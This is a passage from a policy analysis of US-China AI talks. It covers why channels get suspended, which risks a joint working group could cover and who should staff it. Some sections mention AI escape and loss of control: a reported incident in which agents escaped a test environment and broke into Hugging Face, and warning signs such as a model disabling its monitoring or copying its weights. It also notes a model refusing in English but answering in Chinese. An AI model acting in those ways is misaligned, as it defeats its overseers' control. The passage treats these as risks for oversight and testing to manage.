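A list of suspensions makes the relationship look more fragile than it is, since governments announce cancelled meetings but often say little about those that go ahead. Even in August 2022 Beijing was selective. Its eight measures suspended climate talks, but three weeks later American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies. Without it, many of those companies would have had to leave American stock exchanges.

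The 2014 rupture was also narrow. Two months after Beijing left the cyber group, the two governments held their main annual dialogue on strategy and economics, and Chinese ships were taking part in a large American-led naval exercise off Hawaii. In 2024, Beijing halted the formal nuclear talks, and they were still suspended four months later when Biden and Xi issued their statement on keeping humans, rather than AI, in control of nuclear weapons.

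Urgent calls have also sometimes gone through. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a U.S. attack. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and told him that no attack was coming. Relations were very poor at the time, but Li had little to fear from answering, because Milley was calling to reassure Beijing and no Chinese citizen had died and no aircraft had been lost.

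In May 2023, while the military channels were closed, Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi met for two days in Vienna without announcing it beforehand. Similar meetings followed and helped prepare the summit where the leaders agreed to reopen military talks.

### Why governments cut channels

In 2022, Beijing announced the suspension of MMCA meetings within days of Pelosi's visit, along with seven other measures, and later resumed the meetings in much the same form. Nothing about the MMCA had caused the crisis or needed fixing. If Beijing suspended channels because they were not working, one would expect it to complain about the channel, ask for changes and return once it had them. The December 2020 dispute over the MMCA's agenda looks somewhat like that.

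A better explanation is that Beijing suspends talks to send a signal. A Chinese leader who wants to show anger over Taiwan can impose sanctions, hold military exercises or suspend talks, and suspending talks does China the least harm and is easy to reverse. The choice of channels also fits this explanation, because repeatedly calling a meeting essential shows the other side that cancelling it will hurt, and Washington had said for years how much it valued military communication and cooperation on climate.

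American leaders also cut back contact as a signal. Rumsfeld restricted contacts in 2001 and Blinken postponed his trip in 2023 because of public anger at home, not because they had concluded that talking had failed.

Chinese strategists have another reason to resist military channels specifically. American officials have often heard Chinese counterparts compare crisis communication to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. On this view, the risk of an accident discourages American ships and aircraft from operating near China, and a channel that reduced the risk might bring them more often. The argument does not apply well to AI accidents that could hurt China directly. But Beijing might use it against a channel for military AI if it thought the channel would make Washington more willing to send autonomous drones into the South China Sea.

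Unanswered calls may have a different cause from suspended meetings. In 1999 and 2001, Chinese officials may have had nothing to say until their leaders agreed on a position, a difficulty Carla Freeman describes. In 2023, China's defence ministry openly said that it had refused a call. Authorizing a duty officer to acknowledge technical facts could help while leaders are still agreeing on a position, but a government that has decided not to answer can withdraw the authorization.

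China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) concluded from this history that an AI incidents hotline would be "of questionable value". That goes too far. Austin needed his counterpart to answer the phone, but an AI warning sent to technical staff could be useful even if nobody replied, since they could still search their networks for the attack.

### Testing the proposed remedies

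After Pelosi's visit, climate talks resumed more than a year before any of the military ones, which gives some support to Elmgren and Koh's preference for civilian agencies. But civilian agencies also ran the cyber group, the nuclear talks, the human rights dialogue and five of the eight activities that Beijing stopped in August 2022. Civilian cooperation against drugs took about as long to recover as defence policy talks. How channels fared seems to have depended more on what Beijing stood to lose than on which agencies took part.

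A fixed calendar did not prevent the MMCA's suspension in 2022 either, but comparing it with the AI talks suggests that regular dates are a good way to keep talks from being neglected. Regular dates also make a suspension more visible, because officials have to explain why a planned meeting did not take place. That could discourage a government from cancelling quietly, but it could equally make cancelling more attractive to a government that wants attention.

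Keeping a channel out of the news has a similar limit. Few people outside the two militaries had heard of the MMCA before August 2022, but Beijing could still send a signal by naming it in a public list. The Vienna meeting was safer because no outsiders had been told to expect it, so cancelling it would have sent no public message. That kind of secrecy suits two senior officials better than a working group that has to consult companies and report to Congress.

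Leaders' endorsement does little to keep talks going, but it does help restart them. Clinton and Jiang had personally backed the hotline, yet it went unanswered a year later. The nuclear talks followed discussions between Biden and Xi and lasted one round. But the trade talks in 1999, the climate talks in 2022 and the military talks in 2023 and 2024 all resumed shortly after the presidents met. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) presented the April 2024 MMCA session as the first since the leaders had agreed to resume direct military talks. An AI working group might therefore recover faster if its founding document required a meeting within, say, 60 days of any summit.

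None of these measures gives Beijing a stronger reason to keep a channel open. The agreements on trade and auditing survived or recovered quickly because Chinese companies would have suffered without them. Beijing might be similarly reluctant to close an AI channel that regularly gave Chinese technicians warnings they could use. It got much less from the cyber group, which was short-lived and dominated by mutual accusations.

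### Autumn 2026 as a live test

The AI dialogue agreed in September faced several disputes within its first ten weeks. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). A week later Wang Yi called for joint work with the United States on AI rules. Around the start of November, Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from their systems, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

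The U.S. Commerce Department then issued its chip rule on 16 November without the usual public comment period, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Chip smuggling was already in the news when the rule came out. Megaspeed had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The case gave American critics of China an example of leaking technology just as officials were supposed to be arranging technical talks.

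China's foreign ministry called the chip rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two sides (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to return to resolving differences through consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue. Three days after the rule, the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC they had agreed that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good but had not defined "minimum" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

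Neither government has publicly suspended or renounced the dialogue, which is mildly encouraging. Beijing had a ready excuse to link the talks to chips, since both concern AI, and did not use it. In the 2014 cyber dispute, by contrast, Beijing suspended the bilateral cyber working group within hours.

But export controls have seldom caused Beijing to cut a channel. Washington imposed its first sweeping limits on advanced chips for China in October 2022, and five weeks later Xi met Biden in Bali and restarted climate talks. Washington tightened the limits in October 2023, a month before the summit that reopened the military channels. Beijing usually answers trade restrictions with its own and reserves suspensions for disputes over Taiwan, deaths, or charges against its officers, none of which arose in the autumn of 2026.

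Beijing also had trade talks to protect in Shenzhen, where the presidents were discussing tariff cuts on about $60 billion of goods. But the biggest reason for caution is that there was hardly anything to suspend, since no technical session had been announced and no incident line was operating. If officials quietly postponed a November session because of the chip rule, the public record would not show it.

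A harder test may come early in 2027. The tariff truce expires in January, and companies with pending chip sales have until about mid-February to obtain licences under the new rule, so Beijing may not yet have chosen its countermeasures. If the two governments scheduled a meeting of AI experts for those weeks, Beijing would have to decide whether to cancel it, and that decision would be more informative than its silence in November. An arms sale to Taiwan would be an even harder test.

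## Which risks a working group could cover

The lists of results that the two governments published in September 2026 describe the purpose of the AI dialogue only as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". Treasury Secretary Bessent has since named some subjects, such as model testing, but officials setting up a working group would still have to choose which ones to cover. Their choice could affect how long the group lasts, since a government has more reason to keep attending meetings that help protect its own people. Four questions are useful for comparing the candidates:

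- Would both countries suffer from the harm?
- Can experts discuss it without passing on dangerous knowledge or valuable secrets?
- Does each country have experts on it?
- Can officials keep it apart from existing disputes between the two governments?

Both countries have experts on all the main candidate risks, but many of these experts work outside government. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither government yet has institutions that can test models and also have authority over national security. The table gives rough answers to the other three questions.

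| Subject | Would both countries suffer? | Can experts discuss it safely? | Can officials keep it apart from disputes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Yes | Testing methods, but not weapons knowledge | Mostly |
| Use of AI by criminals and terrorists | Yes | Mostly | Yes, until talks turn to open models |
| Flaws in widely used software | Yes | After someone has repaired them | Repairs, but not past cyberattacks |
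| Testing of models before release | Yes | Depends on what the tests measure | Mostly |
| Loss of control | Yes, if the system spreads | Mostly | Yes |
| Open models | Yes | Mostly | No, except for research on safeguards |
| AI in nuclear command | Yes | General principles only | Partly |
| Other military AI | Sometimes | Very little | No |

By these standards, a civilian working group should begin with tests for biological misuse and with loss of control, and could add software repairs later. Nuclear command and other military uses belong in a separate group.

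### What experienced negotiators expect

The most direct evidence on which topics a working group could cover despite U.S.-China tensions is a small survey from September 2026. Kimmel asked seven former U.S. officials and six participants in unofficial talks on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics. The officials had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Respondents scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and on value, meaning its importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

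Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the danger that current or near-future models could help someone make CBRN weapons or explosives;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk.

The first three overlap a lot, since a common fear about AI and biological weapons is that a model would help a terrorist group. Kimmel thinks they did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and because the two governments' interests generally align.

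Both groups thought cooperation on the topics would be valuable, but they disagreed about feasibility. The former officials gave a better than even chance of success to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The people from unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. The former officials did not expect talks on the three misuse topics to succeed, so those topics must rank high because of their perceived value or the unofficial group's optimism.

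Each group's experience may have biased its answers. Former officials have watched many talks with China collapse, while people who give their time to unofficial talks presumably believe that talking works.

The survey also had only 13 respondents, whom Kimmel, a former diplomat, found through professional contacts and referrals. In a group of seven, one person changing a score from 2 to 5 moves the average by more than 0.4 points, so small differences in ranking mean little. Kimmel also did not survey any Chinese officials, whose view of what is feasible matters just as much. The results are still a useful warning from people who know how these talks fail. The respondents thought preventing a biological attack was important but doubted that the two governments would make progress on it.

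Some Chinese experts are more hopeful about the same subjects. Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and would start with cyberattacks and biological threats. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who have spent seven years in a Track 2 dialogue with Chinese experts, also discussed shared concerns about these two dangers in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Xiao thinks the least sensitive subjects may be social ones, such as protecting children and helping workers who lose their jobs to AI. But each government can deal with these mostly on its own, so they are a weak reason to set up a joint group.

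Published documents provide broader evidence of what the two countries have in common. Siddiqui and colleagues, whose paper supplied some of the topics in Kimmel's survey, compared more than 40 government and corporate documents in their original languages. They found moderate or strong overlap in concerns about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, support for involving many kinds of organizations in governance, and ideas about how AI could improve safety.

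This overlap probably makes conversation easier, but it is little help in identifying which conversations would reduce a serious danger. For example, a Chinese bank doesn't need American help to explain why its software refused a loan. Similar wording can also hide disagreement, as Kimmel points out about Xi's phrase "secure and controllable".

### What rivals can safely share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether a country that works with a rival on technical safety would risk advancing dangerous AI abilities worldwide, helping the rival catch up, exposing other sensitive information, or giving the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

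Bucknall and colleagues found that protocols, meaning agreed procedures and definitions, were the safest of the four kinds of work they studied. They rated all four risks "minimal" for protocols, since experts who write one mostly record what both sides already know. Examples of protocols include a common definition of an AI incident and general standards for protecting a model's weights. Research on verification, or ways to check claims about an AI system, was nearly as safe and would mainly help governments that wanted to agree on limits.

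Bucknall and colleagues considered two areas somewhat riskier because they could expose sensitive information: shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters, and evaluations, which test what a model can do. These ratings are judgments, since they did not study actual leaks. They also warn that protocols can become political when governments or companies write standards to suit themselves.

Many American proposals start with testing. Scott Singer of Carnegie, who helped write the paper, wants the two governments to begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. This is compatible with the paper's ratings, because explaining how to organize a test is closer to writing a protocol than to running a joint evaluation. Singer compares such tests to crash tests for cars, except that an AI model changes after its release. Developers update it and users discover new abilities, so experts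 would also need to discuss when to repeat a test.

Singer's limits on disclosure cover testers' prompts as well as specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Testers look for prompting techniques that make a model more capable because they want to know the worst it could do, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which researchers found made it much better at many tasks and which some developers later built into their products.

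In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) suggest that experts share technical details only about tests for evasive abilities, meaning those that would help a model escape human oversight, such as copying itself to an outside server. Experts would not share details of tests for offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon. Guest and Williams consider the evasive tests safer to share because a country gains little from a weapon that its own operators cannot control.

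This rule is harder to apply now than it was in 2024. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they showed that a system that escapes a test environment can also attack another company. Escaping and attacking take many of the same skills. Guest and Williams acknowledged that tests for evasive abilities might help others build more capable agents. Experts should probably treat any test that involves breaking into computers as offensive, even if its purpose is to see whether a model can escape.

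Guest and Williams also point out that the choice of topic can reveal information about a country's AI models. If American experts suddenly asked to discuss biological weapons, their Chinese counterparts might conclude that an unreleased American model had become better at designing them. Officials could reduce this problem by setting the agenda months ahead, so that a topic would not seem prompted by a recent discovery.

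### Testing for biological misuse

An AI model could give a small group the expertise it lacks to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Biological weapons are the best of these for the working group to start with, because a contagious disease could spread to both countries and much of the relevant science is civilian. By contrast, experts who test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapon design may need classified information to tell whether its answers are correct.

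Suppose the working group spends two days on how to test whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. One method is an uplift study, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Testers give volunteers tasks that involve harmless organisms or written plans. Half the volunteers can use the model, while the rest use only internet searches. If the volunteers with the model do much better, the model might also help someone trying to make a dangerous virus.

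| Step | What the experts exchange | What they withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | Broad kinds of misuse, such as help with obtaining or growing a pathogen | The particular steps that specialists think an amateur would find hardest |
| Designing the study | Number and training of volunteers, time allowed, rules for choosing harmless tasks | Any task that closely matches part of making a weapon |
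| Drawing out the model's full ability | Whether testers removed its safeguards, and how long they worked on it | Prompts, methods of extra training, specialist data |
| Scoring | How graders work and settle disagreements | Answer keys and the model's answers |
| Acting on the result | Who decides, what kinds of safeguards follow, when to test again | Results for unreleased models, known ways around safeguards |

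The exchange could be useful even with these omissions. American experts might explain that their first study nearly missed a real effect because most of the volunteers had never used an AI model for laboratory work and needed several days to learn how. The Chinese team could then train its volunteers beforehand. Chinese experts might report that a model had refused dangerous questions in English but answered some of them in Chinese. The Americans would not see the questions, but they would learn to test in both languages. Bucknall and colleagues think international cooperation could be especially helpful for multilingual testing.

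The experts would have more trouble deciding whether to share results. A test might find that 35 percent of volunteers with the model completed a task, compared with 20 percent of those without it. If the model is already public, sharing that result reveals little that a rival could not find out for itself, and it may persuade the other side to run a similar test. If the model is unreleased, sharing the result reveals how capable it is. Guest and Williams note that a sudden increase in precautions can also suggest a new ability, so saying only that the developer has added new safeguards would not fully solve the problem. The group would do better to discuss only released models, though it would then learn about some dangers later.

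American testers might also find that an open Chinese model gives dangerous answers. Telling the developer would help both countries, but Beijing might suspect that Washington would use the finding to argue for banning Chinese models. The two sides could agree in advance that testers will report such findings privately to the developer and keep them confidential for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. The same rule would apply when Chinese testers found a problem in an American model.

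Washington and Beijing have accused each other over the origin of COVID, and discussing laboratory safety could easily revive that argument. Singer rightly notes that better physical security at biological laboratories would reduce the danger, but he expects countries worldwide to adopt it. At least at first, the bilateral group should concentrate on AI models and leave laboratories to a wider forum.

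### Criminals, terrorists and open models

Bessent said the aim of the talks in May was to keep powerful models from non-state actors, according to Semafor. Criminals or terrorists could use them to attack computer networks, commit fraud or make weapons, and both governments have an interest in preventing that. Guest and Williams see a precedent in nuclear weapons, where the United States and China compete but both belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to a group of countries that controls nuclear exports, though Washington argues that China has not always kept its obligations.

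Fraud would be one of the easier subjects. Xiao suggests cooperating against AI-enabled scams and making the two countries' methods for labelling AI-generated content compatible. Police and banks in both countries could benefit, and could compare common types of scam without revealing how any frontier model works.

The two countries would disagree over how to define other kinds of misuse. China requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a filter that blocks bomb-making instructions could also block political criticism. The group could avoid many of these disagreements by discussing only conduct that is a serious crime in both countries.

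Trying to keep dangerous models from criminals and other non-state actors also leads quickly to a dispute about open models, because governments would have to stop developers from releasing those models openly. Beijing would have trouble accepting a general rule against such releases. Under its Global AI Governance Initiative, all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI.

The group could still cover technical work on making open models safer. A developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so testing before release matters even more than for a model the company runs on its own computers. Researchers also want to know whether safeguards can still work after a user retrains the model. Companies in both countries release open models and would gain from an answer. Experts could discuss these questions without deciding which models China should publish.

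Discussions of weight theft need separate limits. Experts could compare general rules about who may have access to a model. But if American engineers described exactly how they protect their weights, Chinese spies could use the information as easily as criminals could. Chinese engineers would have the same worry about American spies.

### Flaws in shared software

Companies and government offices in both countries use many of the same open-source programs, so fixing the flaws that models such as Mythos find can protect both countries. This may be why the former officials in Kimmel's survey were relatively hopeful about this subject. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles could help, but that the work would also require close cooperation.

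The details of a flaw are dangerous until a repair is available and users have had time to install it. American officials would have their own reasons for caution. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and Western researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies use some of the reports. The U.S. government also keeps some flaws secret for its own operations.

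For these reasons, the two governments should probably not exchange details of unrepaired flaws. They could instead endorse a rule that anyone who uses AI to find a serious flaw in open-source software reports it first to the software's maintainers. The maintainers would publish the repair for everyone, and neither government would have to trust the other with the details.

Cyberattacks are a much harder subject than repairs. When Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, he raised deep concerns about Chinese attacks on American civilian infrastructure, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Xi said that no evidence supported the accusation and that China was itself a target, according to *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

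Xiao would like the governments to identify protected types of infrastructure and consider voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities they find unacceptable. Such an agreement could prevent serious harm, but officials drafting it would probably argue about past hacking, as happened in the cyber working group that Beijing suspended in 2014. If they try this at all, they should keep it separate from the work on repairs.

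### Loss of control

An AI system that people could no longer direct or stop might spread to computers in several countries, and neither government could then contain it alone. This risk is also politically easier to discuss than cyberattacks, because neither government accuses the other of losing control of AI on purpose.

On their visit to China in April 2026, Kelly and colleagues described several ways to manage systems that are becoming too complex for people to supervise alone, including layers of monitoring and using AI to oversee other AI. They also presented a method from intelligence work called indications and warning, in which analysts decide beforehand which observable signs are likely to come before a crisis, then watch for them. Before a military attack, the signs might include cancelled leave and unusual fuel movements. For an AI system, they might include attempts to switch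 off its own monitoring or copy its weights to another computer.

A working group could write a shared list of these signs and compare which ones developers in each country can detect. If Chinese developers had a reliable way to notice unauthorized copying and American developers did not, that would be a good subject for the next meeting. The list would also help officials decide when to use the incident channel.

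Guest and Williams recommend three areas of technical research that seem fairly safe to discuss. Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour that may indicate a new danger. Research on power aversion tries to stop systems from seeking more money or influence than their tasks require. Multi-agent safety deals with AI systems that interact, and it depends most on cooperation because the systems may come from different countries. Interactions between even simple programs can cause trouble, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. Experts would still have to avoid describing the private systems they had tried these methods on.

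Loss of control was not among the four leading topics in Kimmel's survey. Some respondents may have found it less concrete than a biological attack, or expected governments to see it that way. Experts can discuss the Hugging Face intrusion as a real case, which should make it easier to persuade officials that the subject is worth their time.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Militaries could use AI in nuclear command to detect an attack, assess it or recommend a response. A false warning or a bad recommendation from these systems could lead to a nuclear war that neither country wanted.

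At their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi declared that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the sentence in nearly identical words, and both reported that the leaders wanted their countries to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the United States and China had never made such a statement before.

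The statement commits each side to the principle that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It does not define human control, ban any particular system or provide a way to check compliance. It is a political statement, not a treaty, so a later leader could abandon it without breaking the law.

A system that launched missiles on its own would clearly violate the principle. But the statement's wording would allow a system that detected what looked like an attack, recommended a response and gave the president four minutes to approve it. A person would still make the decision, even though the president might have no real chance to question the recommendation.

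Bucknall and colleagues write that the leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but neither government's text includes this promise. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua considers a total ban on AI in these systems unrealistic. According to aisafetychina, he would build on the Lima statement with more detailed ways to assess and control the risks, and would ask Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle too.

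Officials could do some of this work without describing their own command systems. They might discuss whether a person should always check an AI system's warning against a separate source, or how much time a commander needs to question a recommendation. They should not reveal which sensors they use, how their networks connect or where their systems have failed.

More detailed work on nuclear command would depend on regular meetings between nuclear officials, which Beijing halted in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. If a civilian AI group took on nuclear command, a similar dispute might stop its work on biology too. The nuclear dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin announced in Shenzhen could be a better place for it, although agreement among three governments would probably take longer.

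### Other military AI

Militaries also use AI to guide drones, analyse intelligence and help commanders plan. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University explains why much of this is hard to discuss. Qi finds some of the most direct competition in individual weapons and units, where each side wants to be faster and more accurate than the other. In larger operations, AI may speed up decisions so much that a local incident becomes a wider conflict before commanders can stop it.

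Qi also worries that AI could help one country find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. A government that feared losing its weapons might feel pressure to use them first. The Lima statement does not address this danger, which would exist even if people remained in control of every launch. Reducing it would probably require at least one side to give up an intelligence advantage, far more than a new working group could expect to achieve.

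The two militaries could share a little about how each applies the general rules it has already published. A Pentagon directive requires developers to design autonomous weapons so that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. China has published a position paper calling for prudence and responsibility in military AI. American and Chinese officers could explain what evidence a reviewer needs before approving a drone that selects its own targets, but they would have to withhold how accurate the drone was and what might deceive it. Qi thinks limited sharing of testing practices may be possible in the future.

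*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) proposes an official dialogue on military AI that would build on the Lima statement. Keeping this dialogue separate makes sense because Beijing has often suspended military talks because of disputes over Taiwan, and suspending talks about drones should not also stop work on biological misuse. Officers could begin by establishing whether the unwritten understanding from the Shenzhen summit covers every military decision that uses AI or only major operations.

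## Which officials should sit at the table

A working group that compares tests for biological misuse needs people who have run such tests and people who can get their governments to act on the results. In the only earlier round of official AI talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the two governments sent mismatched delegations, and the conversation drifted towards trade and export controls.

### The Geneva meeting

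Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security on Biden's National Security Council (NSC), and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion therefore shifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

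According to Asia Society, however, both delegations lacked technical expertise, because Washington had also relied on generalists from the NSC and the State Department. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as technical. Chhabra and Center specialized in technology policy, which would have made them look technical beside diplomats who manage relations with the United States, but neither had a job testing AI models.

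Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in Obama's White House, puts more weight on poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast with Edelman, he called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve.

All of these accounts are American. The statement China's foreign ministry published the day after the meeting did not mention a mismatch. The ministry called the talks professional and constructive, argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, and objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The United States raised concerns in its statement about China's misuse of AI. Both statements are too brief and diplomatic to show who was disappointed or why, but they suggest that each government came with a complaint.

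The discussion therefore probably didn't turn to export controls just because of who attended. Diplomats who handle the whole relationship were likely to bring up chips, but Beijing chose to send them, and engineers with the same instructions would presumably have done the same. Hass proposes that the two governments agree on the agenda before meeting. This would also help with staffing, since a government that knows a meeting will cover test design has a reason to send someone who designs tests.

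Asia Society thinks the choice of delegates also helps explain why the channel disappeared. Center's post at the State Department ended with the change of president in January 2025, and after that nobody there was specifically responsible for arranging a second meeting.

### The expertise-authority gap

In both countries, the people who know most about testing frontier models often lack the power to act on what they find, and the officials with that power cannot test the models. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". No agency in either country performs all five of the functions that Asia Society identifies in the government's work on frontier AI: testing models, reviewing them for national security, weighing the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy, and obtaining decisions from the top leaders.

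Each delegation should include both testers and senior officials. If the talks covered how often developers should repeat a safety test, for example, testers alone could work out which changes to a model call for a new test, but nobody at home would have to follow their advice. Senior officials could endorse repeat testing, but without testers they might not know which changes mattered. Asia Society concludes that leaders create "a channel, not a process" when they endorse talks without giving anyone the means to carry them out.

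The argument rests mainly on an interpretation of what each agency does, and it does not show that bureaucracy matters more than mistrust. Asia Society accepts that mistrust remains fundamental. But the American and Soviet naval reviews fit the idea well, since the officers who attended had both expertise and authority.

### American candidates

The Treasury Department has the best access to the president. Trump put Treasury Secretary Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue, and Bessent has a long-standing interest in AI. But the department has little history of working on AI, and Bessent's small staff would have to coordinate the many agencies that want a place in the talks.

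The State Department has the diplomats, and it knows how to staff a warning channel around the clock because it runs the American end of the line that carries notices under nuclear arms agreements. Elmgren and Koh expect the department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats to deal with AI models that have advanced cyber abilities. The department's arms control bureau would suit talks on nuclear command, but Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach would work for the testing and release of commercial models, because so much business depends on them. The State Department would have to rely on others for technical knowledge of those models.

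The Commerce Department's CAISI has the largest pool of people in the U.S. government who can test frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, because he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder how long any CAISI delegate would last. They would also know that CAISI belongs to the department that issues chip controls and has published assessments of Chinese models.

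The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, has far more influence. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, security agencies work with CAISI on a classified process for assessing the cyber abilities of new models, and developers can give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The NSA will insist on a large role in this work. But its director also commands the military's cyber forces, so the same person is responsible for attacking networks and defending them. Asia Society considers the agency a poor choice for the early meetings. For discussing software repairs, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body that helps companies defend themselves, would arouse less suspicion.

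Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether the models could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. They also worked with Anthropic on a classifier, a program that identifies dangerous questions about nuclear technology. Asia Society thinks any talks on CBRN weapons would need experts from these institutions. However, the experts could say very little about their results, and the espionage accusations that ended exchanges with Chinese nuclear laboratories in the 1990s would make both sides careful.

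No single White House official has clearly been in charge of AI policy since David Sacks left his post as the president's AI adviser in March 2026. Michael Kratsios's science and technology office has concentrated on promoting AI. Asia Society hoped Trump would appoint a successor to Sacks who could coordinate the agencies and deal with industry and foreign governments.

On 4 October Trump announced something close to this, a task force he named the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of the four is from the State,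 Treasury or Commerce departments.

The task force has the access that CAISI lacks, but its work seems to be mainly domestic. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes it as using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. Clayton does not seem hostile to dealing with Beijing. In July he said the two countries could work together economically despite their geopolitical problems (Quaggin, 2026, *Trump intel pick to play 'helpful' role in agreeing economic strategy*). But if the head of the American intelligence agencies led a delegation, Chinese officials would probably suspect its questions about their models were meant to collect intelligence. His task force would be more useful at home, where it could press American companies to apply what the two sides had learned.

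### Chinese candidates

China has more agencies that claim authority over AI than the United States does, and their responsibilities overlap. The table draws on Asia Society's survey of these agencies and adds some judgments about how they would fare in talks.

| Body | What it would bring | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Negotiators with experience of international AI talks | Technical staff, and the rank to direct other ministries |
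| Cyberspace Administration | Power to require security assessments of AI models | Distance from censorship, which is part of its job |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Technical standards and close links with industry | Authority over national security |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Influence over research; a vice minister attended the Paris AI summit in 2025 | Strong powers to regulate companies |
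| National Development and Reform Commission | Growing influence over AI policy and investment | Expertise in model safety |
| Commerce Ministry | Export controls and experience of trade talks with Washington | Technical expertise, and the final say in sensitive cases |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Knowledge of cybercrime and cyberattacks | The ability to speak openly about either |
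| People's Liberation Army | Knowledge of military AI | A role in civilian safety, and reliable contact with Americans |

China's foreign ministry sent the people who manage relations with the United States to the Geneva talks. For its AI dialogue with Britain, it chose Sun Xiaobo, who heads the arms control department and is also the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs. Sending Sun to meet the Americans would suggest that Beijing saw the talks as more about risk than about the relationship. Sun would still need outside help, since the ministry relies heavily on scholars such as Xue Lan and Fu Ying of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

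The Cyberspace Administration comes closest to combining expertise with authority. Developers of large language models must pass its security assessment and register before offering a service to the public, so it can require assessments that CAISI can only request. In September 2025, a standards committee and the national cyber emergency centre, under the Administration's guidance, issued the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and grades risks by severity. Asia Society considers the framework a natural starting point for technical talks.

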